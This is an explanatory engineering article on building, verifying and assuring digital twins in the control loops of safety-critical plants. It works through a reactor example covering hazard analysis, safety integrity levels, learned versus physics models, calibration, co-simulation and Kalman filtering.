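# Digital twins in the control loops of safety-critical industrial plants: how they are built, verified and assured

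## What a digital twin in a control loop is

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical thing, such as a jet engine or a chemical reactor, that is updated with measurements as that thing changes. The term came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, according to the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), and much of the early work tracked the condition of airframes and aircraft engines. In an industrial plant, a twin can also help control the plant it models, for example by predicting how far a valve should open, so errors in the model become errors in how the plant runs.

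### The plant and its controls

A plant is the equipment or process under control, such as a distillation column or a power station. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a control loop as made up of sensors, controllers and actuators. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature. The controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value the operators want, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, carries out the command. The plant responds, and the next measurement picks up the response. This return path is called feedback, and the whole arrangement is called a closed loop. In an open loop, fixed settings determine the output and do not change in response to the plant.

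Control loops are often layered, with a slow loop supplying the set point for a fast one. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. A twin fits most easily into a slow upper loop because a detailed simulation takes time to run, and a plain controller in the loop below can hold the temperature while it does.

Plants that can hurt people usually have a protection system alongside the control system. When a reading crosses a preset limit, the protection system brings the plant to a safe state, often by shutting it down. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes trips, which act once the plant has passed such a limit, from interlocks, which block a control action that might start a hazard. HSE wants both to be "sufficiently independent" of the control system. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group named after the main functional-safety standard,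 explains that separation reduces the failures that would disable control and protection together. For nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes separation a formal design criterion. If a component shared by both systems fails, the protection system must still meet its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

Control and safety systems are less separate than they used to be. NIST describes integrated products in which the safety system passes information to the control system, though the safety part must still comply with its own standard. That standard also uses safety integrity levels to grade how reliably each safety function must work. When a digital twin is used for control, the separation is meant to keep a bad model from disabling the shutdown, even if it spoils a batch. The separation helps much less if both systems read the same thermometer.

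### A reactor to work with

Take a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, with coolant to carry the heat away. Let x be the temperature's deviation from the set point in °C. Let u be the deviation of the coolant flow from normal, which can range from −2 to 2. Let w be a disturbance, meaning anything else that warms or cools the vessel, such as a change in the feed. Every 10 seconds the temperature moves on by one step:

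next x = 1.05x − 0.5u + w

The numbers are made up for illustration. A straight-line rule like this one could describe a real vessel only near its set point.

The 1.05 means that a deviation grows if left uncorrected. With normal cooling and no disturbance, a deviation of 1 °C becomes 1.05 °C after ten seconds, doubles in a little under two and a half minutes, and reaches 4.3 °C after five minutes. Likewise, a vessel that is slightly too cool makes less heat and gets cooler still. Real reactors can behave like this. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), in an issue on runaway accidents, explains that the heat a reaction produces rises exponentially with temperature, while the heat removed by cooling rises only linearly. Where production rises faster than removal, a reactor that is too warm gets warmer. If removal rose faster, the factor would be below 1 and the temperature would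 settle by itself.

Because u is limited, the coolant can remove at most 1 °C per step. At 20 °C above the set point, the reaction alone adds 1 °C per step, so beyond that the temperature keeps rising even with the valve fully open. A steady disturbance that adds 0.2 °C per step lowers this threshold to 16 °C above the set point. Any controller, with or without a twin, has to act well before the temperature reaches the threshold.

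A minimal twin of this reactor would be the equation running on a computer, with live temperature readings and a way to correct the 1.05 and the 0.5 as the vessel ages. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) adopts an account in which a twin has at least a model, a growing set of data and a way to update the model from the data.

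### Model, shadow and twin

The National Academies' definition requires somewhat more. It calls for "virtual information constructs" that reproduce a system's structure, surroundings and behavior. The twin must also take in new data from its physical counterpart as it runs, be able to make predictions, and inform valuable decisions. Two-way interaction between the virtual and the physical is central to the definition. The committee deliberately included prediction because decisions need predictions that go beyond existing data. A screen showing only the reactor's current temperature would not qualify, but a program that also forecast the temperature five minutes ahead for each of several valve positions could.

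Another common test depends only on which way data flow without human help. Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins. A digital model has no automatic connection to the plant, so somebody has to enter the data. A digital shadow receives data automatically but sends nothing back. Data flow automatically in both directions between a digital twin and the plant, and a change in the twin changes the plant. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a car's design drawing as an example of a model and its dashboard display of speed and mileage as an example of a shadow. Kritzinger and Karner found many models and shadows in the manufacturing literature but few twins. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital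 Twin* that shadows are also typical of nuclear sites that isolate their networks against attack.

Sources disagree on whether a digital twin must act on the plant automatically. On a strict reading of the data-flow test, it must. If an operator reads a recommendation and turns the valve by hand, the return flow is manual and the system is a digital shadow. The National Academies' committee disagrees and counts loops that include a human. So does *Digital Twin-based Control Co-Design of Full Vehicle Active Suspensions* (2025), because in many practical cases the return path runs through human decision-makers. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) requires a twin to be able to control the system, but includes a category of human-supervised twins that have this ability without permission to use it. The UK government's *Digital Twin (official)* (2025) is the most cautious.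 It allows a twin to inform the control system but not to be an integral part of it, and it requires the plant to stay safe when the connection to the twin drops.

Definitions also differ on timing. One from the US nuclear regulator, which Theos and colleagues quote, requires synchronisation "at a frequency and fidelity sufficient to maintain state concurrence". Mertens and Denil do not require real-time mirroring. The international standard ISO/IEC 30173, as Designing Buildings' *The ISO answer to what is a digital twin* reports, requires data connections that let the physical and the digital converge, but its definition does not specify who or what acts on the result. Other definitions list a twin's components. *Towards an Asset Administration Shell Maturity Model* (2026) describes a scheme in which these include the physical object, its data, the models and the services built on them.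 BSI (2026), the British standards body, sets out separate standards for manufacturing, the built environment and industry at large, so the disagreement will probably last.

For safety work the wider definition seems better, because an operator who accepts nearly every recommendation closes the loop about as fully as a direct connection would, only more slowly, and a model error reaches the valve either way. The twin of PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor, is hard to categorise. Theos and colleagues built it to estimate the reactor's condition and forecast its behaviour in step with its operation, and they describe it as returning predictive control and recommended actions to the reactor through a two-way link and a testbed. Whether a person acts on that output matters a great deal for who is responsible, but much less for whether the forecast is right.

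### Once round the loop

Suppose the example reactor is 2 °C too warm and its twin runs every 10 seconds. Each time, the twin picks the coolant flow that should reduce the deviation to four-fifths of its present value by the next run.

The loop begins with a measurement, which can be wrong. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, stresses that a twin never has direct access to the physical state, only to sensor readings. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) treats noisy sensors and drifting sensors as separate faults. The distinction matters because smoothing reduces noise but does not remove bias. If the reactor's thermometer reads 1 °C low, the vessel will settle 1.25 °C above the set point under the rule above, while the display shows it only 0.25 °C above. A reading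 may also be missing altogether. In 2012 a tank of acrylic acid exploded at a Japanese chemical works, killing a firefighter. The European Commission's bulletin lists too few thermometers among the causes, since the staff could not detect the reaction until it was well under way.

The twin then uses the reading to correct its estimate of the plant's present condition (engineers call this state estimation) and, more slowly, the numbers in its model. This step fails when the model isn't updated to match changes in the plant, which Mertens and Denil say usually come from maintenance, wear and user error. If deposits on the cooling surface have cut the true value from 0.5 to 0.3 but the twin still uses 0.5, the temperature will come back at half the predicted rate.

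The twin then predicts 2.1 °C at the next step if the coolant stays as it is and 1.6 °C if u goes to 1. Predictions go wrong outside the conditions that the model's builders have checked, which the UK government's definition calls the validation envelope. For example, a model fitted near the reactor's set point has no term for the secondary decomposition reactions that may start once a batch has overheated. These reactions, described in the Commission's bulletin, release more heat.

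The decision is u = 1, since 1.6 is four-fifths of 2. A small error near a threshold can have a large effect here. Saad Saoud simulated 20 building zones in which a controller turns up the ventilation at 1000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and compared it with an ideal controller given the true concentration. Their decisions differed on 2.59% of steps, and on 7% when the sensors drifted eight times as fast. Air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed in these simulations, but that result doesn't carry over to the reactor. In Saad Saoud's equations, the carbon dioxide closes about 28% of the gap to its equilibrium every 15 minutes, so the effect of a wrong decision fades. In the reactor, the effect grows by a factor of 1.05 every 10 seconds until something corrects it.

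The valve now has to act, but it may stick, or the coolant pump may stop. The temperature then goes to 2.1 °C instead of 1.6 °C. Cooling system failure is the most common cause of thermal runaway, according to the Commission's bulletin. If the twin logs the command instead of the actual flow, its next update may also lower the 0.5 to fit the data, even though the valve is at fault.

Ten seconds later the thermometer delivers a new reading, which reflects the plant's response to the twin's command. If the reading arrives late, the twin will correct a deviation that the previous command has already reduced, and it will cool too much. This can happen even when every component is working properly. The National Academies warn that coupling the elements of a twin can create instabilities that are new to the combined system, so checking each element separately is not enough.

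### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The National Academies define verification narrowly, as checking whether a program correctly solves the equations of its model. This should catch an error such as a programmer typing +0.5u instead of −0.5u. Control engineers also use the word more broadly, for checking that any system or program meets its specification, so they can verify a whole loop against a requirement such as "never more than 10 °C above the set point". Neither kind of verification checks whether 1.05 is the right number for this vessel.

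That is a matter for validation, which determines how well a model represents the real world for its intended uses. Mertens and Denil analyse a standard definition and find that a model is valid only over a certain range of conditions, to a certain accuracy and for a certain purpose. Anyone who uses it outside that range or for another purpose has to validate it again. A reactor model that is good enough to schedule the cleaning of the coolant pipes may not be good enough to move the valve. Mertens and Denil also cite a test that suits control well, under which a valid model leads to decisions like those an engineer would reach by experimenting on the real system, if that were feasible.

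Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far a prediction may be wrong and how much each source of error contributes. Suppose the engineers know only that the reactor's growth factor is between 1.03 and 1.07. Starting from 1 °C, with normal cooling and no disturbance, the prediction for the next step ranges from 1.03 to 1.07 °C, a difference too small to matter. Five minutes ahead, it ranges from 2.4 to 7.6 °C. An operator deciding whether to intervene needs to know that the value could reach 7.6 °C, which the equation's single figure of 4.3 °C doesn't show.

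Engineers can do most of this work for an ordinary simulation before they use the results. The National Academies conclude that a twin needs it continually, because the plant, data, models and decisions at stake all keep changing. The findings also serve as evidence in the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and that argument may not hold if the reactor has changed since the findings were made.

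## Deciding what the twin may do and how reliable it must be

Engineers need to decide how much authority the twin gets before they build it, because that determines what they must prove about it and how reliable the shutdown system backing it up has to be. A wrong forecast on a screen affects the plant only when somebody acts on it, but if the twin also drives the coolant valve, the same forecast changes the plant within ten seconds.

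### Five degrees of authority

A twin that only displays information might give the reactor's operators an estimate of something no sensor measures, such as how much deposits have reduced the cooling. Its builders have to show that the estimate is accurate enough for what the operators do with it, and that the screen makes it obvious when data are out of date.

When a twin advises operators, the outcome also depends on the accuracy of its forecast and how they react to it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system that would warn operators of hydrogen leaks while a ship takes on fuel. It estimates the leak rate from the first ten seconds of readings, then forecasts how the gas will spread. The forecast concentration was off by about 1.8 percentage points on average. Hydrogen can burn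 in air from 4%, so the gas could still be flammable when the forecast is 3%. The system also gives operators a map of the uncertainty in each forecast, and a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. The data came from a 5.8-metre test channel, so the error in a real ship's compartment could be larger.

According to *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020), assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. To meet that condition, the operator needs enough time to intervene and a source of information other than the twin.

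When the twin changes set points, no person checks each change, but a simple controller still acts between the twin and the plant. If the twin may move the reactor's target temperature by up to 3 °C either way, a bad choice shifts the vessel's temperature by about 3 °C at most, provided that the lower controller works and the vessel is safe at every target in that range. The engineers must prove both conditions. They must also show that the two loops don't make each other oscillate, which can happen if the twin moves the target faster than the controller can follow.

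Direct commands remove that buffer. The twin can command any action the valve allows, so the evidence has to cover the whole loop, including what happens when messages arrive late and what the valve does if the twin's computer stops.

The requirements are strictest when the twin is part of a safety function, for example when its forecast triggers the shutdown. It must then work after something else has already gone wrong, which is also when the plant is most likely to be outside the conditions the twin's builders checked. The builders must show that it works in that situation to a stated safety integrity level (SIL). If the twin also controls the valve, a single model error can both overheat the vessel and prevent the shutdown.

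### Finding the unsafe commands

One likely way for a twin to cause harm is through a command that is wrong at that moment, even though every part is working. Engineers often look for hazards by asking what happens when each part breaks, which misses such accidents. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on the commands instead. The analysts name the hazards, draw who controls what, ask when each command would be unsafe, and then look for causes. The *STPA Handbook* recommends starting before the design is fixed, so that the results can shape it.

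For the example reactor, the hazard is a temperature past the point of no return, which is 20 °C above the set point when there is no disturbance. The control structure has the operator at the top, the twin below, and the valve and vessel at the bottom, with readings coming back up. In the *STPA Handbook*, analysts give each controller responsibilities, work out what information it needs to meet them, and derive the required measurements from that. The twin is responsible for adding cooling in time, so it needs information on the temperature, the actual coolant flow and how strongly that flow cools the vessel. With only a thermometer, it couldn't distinguish a stuck valve from a fouled cooling surface, so the analysis produces a requirement for a flow meter.

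A command can be unsafe in four ways. The times below follow from the reactor's equation and assume that nothing else intervenes.

| Kind of unsafe command | In the example reactor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The vessel is 2 °C too warm and the twin leaves the coolant at normal flow | Passes 20 °C after 8 minutes |
| Wrongly given | The vessel is at its set point and the twin cuts the coolant to the minimum | Passes 20 °C after 2½ minutes |
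| Given too late | A disturbance adds 0.2 °C per step and the twin waits 5½ minutes before ordering full cooling | Has passed 16 °C, the limit with this disturbance, and keeps heating |
| Stopped too soon | The vessel is 15 °C too warm and the twin ends full cooling after one minute | Has cooled only to 13.3 °C, then passes 20 °C after another 1½ minutes |

Each entry includes the circumstances because no command is unsafe in all of them. Cutting the coolant, for example, is right when a vessel is too cold. The times also show how long an operator has to override the twin, and 2½ minutes is not long to notice a wrong command, work out what is happening and take over.

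The handbook also counts a command as wrongly given if it is too weak. If deposits have cut the cooling effect from 0.5 to 0.3, full cooling removes only 0.6 °C per step, and the point of no return drops from 20 °C to 12 °C. A twin still using 0.5 would wrongly treat 14 °C as recoverable. Cooling for too long can also be dangerous, since unreacted feed can build up in a cold vessel and react all at once when it warms. The reactor's equation has no term for this buildup, so simulations with this twin would not reveal the hazard, and the analysts need a chemist to help identify it.

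The last step is to ask what could lead the twin to give each unsafe command. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) includes a diagram of places to look around the loop, including an incorrect process model (the controller's picture of what it controls), inaccurate measurements, delayed feedback, a faulty actuator and conflicting commands from another controller. In a twin the process model is software, so "incorrect process model" and "model-plant mismatch" are the same fault. Conflicting commands are easy to overlook. If an operator closes the valve by hand while the twin is opening it, the twin may respond by commanding it to open further.

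An advisory twin still needs analysis, because the operator becomes the controller and relies partly on the twin's screen to understand the plant. STPA identifies ways things can go wrong but not how likely they are, so engineers also need calculations to set a reliability target.

### How reliable the shutdown must be

IEC 61508, the main functional-safety standard, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). If the plant needs a safety function at most once a year, the SIL limits the chance that the function fails when needed. If the plant needs the function more often or all the time, the SIL limits its dangerous failures per hour.

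| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) does not allow a failure target below the SIL 4 range for a single system, so a plant that needs greater reliability than that needs a different design.

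Suppose the reactor's cooling fails once every 10 years. The automatic shutdown should then stop the reaction. If it doesn't, a relief valve should let the pressure out, and that valve fails 1 time in 100. The owners will tolerate 4 accidents per million years of operation. Writing p for the chance that the shutdown fails when needed:

0.1 × 0.01 × p = 0.000004 per year, so p = 0.004

The shutdown may fail 0.4% of the time, which is SIL 2. Now add a twin whose errors also overheat the vessel now and then, so that the shutdown has to act once every 2 years instead of once every 10:

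0.5 × 0.01 × p = 0.000004 per year, so p = 0.0008

The allowance falls to 0.08%, which is in the SIL 3 range. The shutdown has not changed, but it is no longer reliable enough. The owners can buy a better one, add another layer of protection, reduce the twin's authority, or put a safety filter between the twin and the valve to block dangerous commands.

The same calculation limits how often the twin's errors may trigger a demand on the shutdown. The best SIL 2 shutdown, which fails on 0.1% of demands, can handle 0.4 demands a year. Cooling failures account for 0.1, leaving 0.3 for the twin, or one every three years and four months. A twin that runs every 10 seconds makes about 3.15 million decisions a year, so at most about one decision in ten million may lead to a demand on the shutdown.

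Multiplying the numbers assumes that the failures are independent. In the example, the twin adds 0.4 demands a year. Suppose that 1 in 100 of those comes from a thermometer that reads low, and that the shutdown relies on the same thermometer. The shutdown then misses all of those demands, and only the relief valve is left. This one cause would produce 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 40 accidents per million years, which is ten times the tolerable rate. Flehmig and colleagues feed the same sensor readings to their forecast and to the shutdown. Sharing sensors matters less there, because a bad forecast can't start a leak, but a faulty sensor could still mislead the operators and delay the shutdown at the same time.

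The twin's own error rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Software failures come from mistakes in specification, design or code. Engineers call these systematic failures, and IEC accepts that their probability "cannot in general be quantified". IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, deals with this by capping what engineers may claim for ordinary control systems. Under its 2016 edition, they may not assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build it to the safety standard. If they count the control system as a layer of protection, they may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

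Under that cap, even an excellent twin must be assumed to cause about 0.09 demands a year. Adding these to the demands from cooling failures roughly halves the shutdown's allowed failure probability, from 0.4% to 0.21%, which is still SIL 2. The cap sets the lowest rate that may be assumed. It does not show that a given twin achieves that rate, and a new learned controller may well do worse.

### Why learned models fit the standards badly

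IEC 61508 requires a disciplined process in place of the missing probabilities. The draft of its software part, which IEC circulated in February 2025, covers the steps from written safety requirements through design, coding and several levels of testing to validation, and includes tables of techniques to choose from. A team that meets all the requirements may claim the target failure rate for the safety function, although nobody has measured the rate of systematic failures.

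This works if somebody has written down what the software should do. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, and usually no document states the right output for each input. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, warns that a learned model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases, and that adding many common observations can bias it away from rare but real behaviour. Ten years of logs from a well-run reactor, for example, might contain almost nothing from near a runaway. A model that keeps learning in service also moves away from the behaviour its developers tested.

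The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little guidance on any of this. Its software tables list artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults. *AI at work* (2021) reports that the standard neither recommends nor advises against this use at SIL 1, and Braband and Schäbe report that it is "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A team can still use a "not recommended" technique if it justifies the choice to the assessor. Braband and Schäbe also argue that the entry doesn't really cover a learned model used for ordinary control, because such a model isn't correcting a fault. ISO/IEC notes that some other functional-safety standards forbid AI outright.

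Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned model as a statistical component with its own failure probability, and giving it part of the budget that the standard reserves for random hardware failures. Suppose the reactor's shutdown used a learned model, with 0.3% of its 0.4% allowance going to the hardware and 0.1% to the model. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than 0.1% of demands, the engineers would need about 3,000 representative demands without a failure. With one demand every ten years, they would have to simulate most of them, and the claim would then depend on the simulation being right in the very conditions where plant data are scarce. The proposal describes a learned model accurately, but it replaces a problem of software process with a problem of sampling, which may be no easier for rare events.

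It is hard to show from a service record that a twin is reliable enough. By Braband and Schäbe's figures, an argument from past use requires 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. One reactor would need more than 340 years to reach the lower figure. A fleet of identical plants would accumulate the hours sooner, but their twins differ by design because each one follows its own plant. Flehmig and colleagues regard the use of such arguments for AI as an open question. Each update makes the argument harder to support, since hours run with the old model are weak evidence for the new one.

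These objections do not apply to every twin. ISO/IEC expects developers to be able to show that a transparent model based on known science meets functional-safety requirements. The reactor's equation nearly fits that description, since an engineer can check its two adjustable numbers against a heat balance, but a neural network trained to replace the equation is far from fitting it.

### Sorting uses of AI by role and technology

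ISO/IEC sorts uses of AI in two ways, by role and by technology. The role gives a usage level from A to D:

- **A1 and A2:** the AI is part of a safety-related system. At A1 it can make the system's decisions automatically. At A2 it can't, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- **B1 and B2:** developers use the AI only while creating the safety-related system, with the same split over automatic decisions.
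- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function, and separation and controls on its behaviour keep it from having any effect.

A twin that triggers the reactor's shutdown would be at A1, and one that checks the shutdown's sensors at A2. Twins that change set points or move the valve belong at C, because ISO/IEC's example of that level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, the effect covered by the SIL arithmetic above. A display can be at D if it is properly separated.

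A twin that advises operators is harder to classify. Level C looks like a better fit for the hydrogen forecaster than level D, which Flehmig and colleagues chose because the emergency shutdown is independent of it. The forecaster is meant to let operators act before the shutdown has to, which lowers the demand rate on the shutdown. ISO/IEC includes such extra risk reduction in level C as long as a failure of the AI isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The difference between the levels would matter if a shipowner used the forecaster to justify a less reliable shutdown, because that condition would then no longer hold.

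The technology falls into one of three classes. As Flehmig and colleagues explain them, developers can use existing functional-safety standards to build and review Class I technology, but can do so only partly for Class II and not at all for Class III. The reactor's equation is probably Class I. A neural network could be Class II or III, depending on what its developers can show about it.

### Where the standards stand

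TR 5469 offers only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. BSI describes the new specification as joint work by the international committees for AI and for functional safety. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development that October.

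The new edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the final drafts of Part 1, the general requirements, and Part 3, on software, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The changes IEC lists for the software part include new requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. That could be a lot of work for a twin whose model changes every week.

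The biggest change for learned models is in the scope of IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, which covers Class I software on its own but Class II software only together with TS 22440. The draft excludes Class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. If the final text keeps this wording and is published before TS 22440, developers of Class II software will need a specification that isn't finished. Until it is, the easiest design to justify to an assessor is probably one that keeps the learned model out of the safety function, counts the model's errors as demands on that function, and includes a shutdown system that can handle them.

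## Building the twin and estimating the plant's state

Builders have to decide how much of the twin's model to base on physics and how much on data. A physics-based model is usually easier to check, but a full physical simulation can take hours to predict the plant's next ten seconds.

### Physics, learned and hybrid models

A physics-based model calculates the plant's behaviour from known laws, such as the conservation of energy. A learned model is a flexible function, often a neural network, fitted to examples of that behaviour. The examples may come from plant records or from a detailed simulation. A model trained on a simulation to replace it is called a surrogate. A hybrid model has both physical and learned parts.

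| Model | Speed | Data needed | Outside the data | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed physics | Minutes to days per run | Little, mostly to set parameters | Reasonable while the same physics applies | Engineers can inspect the equations, though there may be many |
| Simplified physics | Often a fraction of a second | Little | Fails when a neglected effect starts to matter | Easiest, with few equations and parameters |
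| Learned model | Usually a fraction of a second | Hundreds to many thousands of examples | Can be badly wrong without warning | Mostly by testing |
| Hybrid | Depends on the physical part | Fewer examples than a purely learned model | Depends on which part dominates there | Inspection for the physics, testing for the rest |

Behaviour outside the data matters most for safety, because the logs of a well-run plant contain little from near an accident. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* that feedback control can further narrow the range of conditions in the logs. A physics-based model of the example reactor could still include the decomposition reactions of an overheated batch, if its builders think of them.

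Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, reviewed learned models of reactor cores and concluded that the models still need to generalise better. *DNA* (2026), which proposes a hybrid design for industrial twins, attributes the slow adoption of data-driven models in safety-critical industry to their opacity.

Some hybrids are easier to check than others. *An Exemplar of a Digital Twin in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) describes a fluid-loop twin that uses an ordinary physical simulation of pressure, flow and temperature. When the simulation differs from the plant, one learned model identifies which physical parameters are responsible and another estimates their corrected values. An engineer can reject a correction that implies an impossible pipe or pump. A physics-informed neural network is instead trained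 with a penalty for predictions that break the physical equations. Chen and colleagues warn that this penalty can hinder later updates if the equations omit something relevant. The fluid-loop design seems better for control because its learned models output physically meaningful values.

### Why real-time use favours surrogates

Many twins use model predictive control to choose commands. The controller uses the model to test many plans over a short future period, applies the first step of the best plan, and starts again with the next reading. Each decision may therefore need hundreds of model runs. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) examines a pressurised water reactor that must follow changing electricity demand, where simulating the plant is the computational bottleneck.

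The controls of Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, work on a one-second cycle, but Theos and colleagues report that their neutron simulation typically took 2 hours on a computing cluster and their heat and flow simulation 8.6 hours. The neutron simulation was about 7,000 times too slow to make one prediction per cycle. A surrogate lets most of this computation be done before the plant starts.

The replacement can be a simplified physics model instead of a learned one. *GURU* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated reactor that uses a few equations for power and temperature, with parameters taken from detailed neutron simulations. The controller can evaluate thousands of possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. The system relies on these equations only inside their domain of validity, and each command must pass a final check against a separate set of validated physics models.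 Chen and colleagues also say that a twin doesn't need machine learning if it can run fast enough without it. Builders should probably try simplified physics first, since it is easier to justify to an assessor.

A surrogate also has to stay accurate when its predictions feed into further predictions, because small errors compound, as they did in the example reactor's five-minute forecast. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend training the surrogate to reduce its error over many steps and testing it over the whole period that the controller looks ahead.

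### From a list of quantities to live data

The builders start with the decision the twin has to support, then work out which quantities it must predict, how accurately and how far ahead. The PUR-1 team aimed for over 90% accuracy, a ten-second forecast and at least five signals monitored at once. The builders should also check at this stage what inputs each model will need in service. A simulation supplies every internal temperature and material property for training, but Chen and colleagues warn that some of these may be late or missing in a running plant, which makes an otherwise accurate surrogate useless.

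The next step is to choose and install the instruments. The hazard analysis of the example reactor already called for a flow meter as well as a thermometer. Installing a sensor can take trial and error. At PUR-1, an ultrasonic sensor that measured the position of a test rod picked up reflections from nearby objects. The team smoothed the readings with a moving average and moved the sensor and its target. Smoothing alone would have made the signal lag behind the rod.

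Calibration means adjusting the model's parameters until its predictions match measurements. In the example reactor these parameters are 1.05 and 0.5, and ordinary operating records may not be enough to find them. To cut each deviation to four-fifths of its size, the twin always sets u to half of x. Values of 1.05 and 0.5 fit the resulting records exactly, but so do 0.95 and 0.3, because 1.05 − 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.5 both equal 0.8. More records of the same kind would not show which pair is right. The difference matters if the cooling fails, because the temperature runs away with 1.05 but settles by itself with 0.95.

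To tell the models apart, engineers have to depart from the rule that sets the valve. If they leave the coolant at normal flow for one step when the vessel is 2 °C too warm, the right model predicts that it will then be 2.1 °C too warm, and the wrong one predicts 1.9 °C. A thermometer with a typical error of 1 °C can't reliably show that difference in one test, so they would have to repeat the test many times or let the temperature drift for longer, which is riskier. Chen and colleagues describe predictive controllers that do some of this automatically by steering the plant towards informative conditions within its operating limits.

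If the twin needs a surrogate, the builders next run the calibrated simulation across the conditions the surrogate must cover. The PUR-1 team needed about 2,500 neutron simulations with the control rods at different heights, which would have taken 5,000 hours of computing at 2 hours each. It found settings that cut each run to about 18 minutes with little loss of accuracy, reducing the total to 750 hours. Plant data for checking the result are easier to get from some reactors than others. The University of Texas' *NETL TRIGA Digital Twin* page describes a research reactor that starts up daily, changes power often and can be pulsed, so it supplies far more varied data than a power station running steadily.

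The last step is to connect live data. Each value needs the right name, unit and timestamp, and the twin needs a rule for handling missing data. At PUR-1, a small program checks and standardises the inputs to each model before they reach it, and a database records where each signal came from and which models use it. This work is tedious, but a missing connection can disable a twin even when its equations are good.

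### Running separately built models together

Different teams often model different parts of a plant in different software. Co-simulation runs these models side by side. Each model advances on its own, and they exchange values only at set moments, which *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls communication points. A common standard, the Functional Mock-up Interface, makes the models compatible. *Integrating SystemC TLM into FMI 3.0 Co-Simulations with an Open-Source Approach* (2025) explains that the standard packages each model as an archive with compiled code and a file describing its variables. Between exchanges, each model runs on assumed values for its inputs from the others, and the simplest assumption is that these inputs stay constant. Suppose water runs from one tank to another at a rate that falls steadily from 10 to 8 litres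 per second over the one second between exchanges. If the model of the upper tank holds the flow at 10 while the model of the lower tank follows it exactly, 10 litres leave and only 9 arrive. Exchanging values every half second would reduce the loss from one litre to half a litre.

Shorter steps usually reduce the error, but Kyllingstad (2025) showed in *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes* that switching to them partway through a simulation can increase it. If the flow between the tanks rises from 8 to 10 with one-second steps, the simulation gains a litre of water, and it loses that litre if the flow returns to 8 with the same steps. If the flow returns to 8 with half-second steps, the simulation loses only half a litre, so half a litre of extra water remains. Kyllingstad found the effect in simulations of a spring and of two connected tanks, and suggests limiting how abruptly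 the step size changes.

### Estimating the plant's state

Once the twin is running, it has two sources of information about the plant's present condition: its own prediction and the latest readings. Both contain errors. A Kalman filter combines them, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance, which is the average squared error. Suppose the model predicts that a vessel is at 80 °C, with a variance of 4, and the thermometer reads 83 °C, with a variance of 1. The typical errors are then 2 °C and 1 °C. The weight on the reading is called the gain:

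gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

estimate = 80 + 0.8 × (83 − 80) = 82.4 °C

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The new variance is smaller than either of the old ones, so the estimate is better than the prediction or the reading alone. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) derives the gain by finding the weight that minimizes the variance of the result. If the errors are independent, a gain of K gives a variance of (1 − K)² × 4 + K² × 1, which is lowest at K = 0.8. The filter then predicts the next temperature from 82.4 °C, adds variance for the model's errors, and repeats the update when a new reading arrives.

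The filter can't work out the true variances from one reading. Engineers have to supply them, and they can get them wrong:

| Variances given to the filter | Gain | Estimate | Variance it reports | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.8 | 82.4 °C | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prediction given as 0.25, really 4 | 0.2 | 80.6 °C | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Reading given as 1, really 16 | 0.8 | 82.4 °C | 0.8 | 10.4 |

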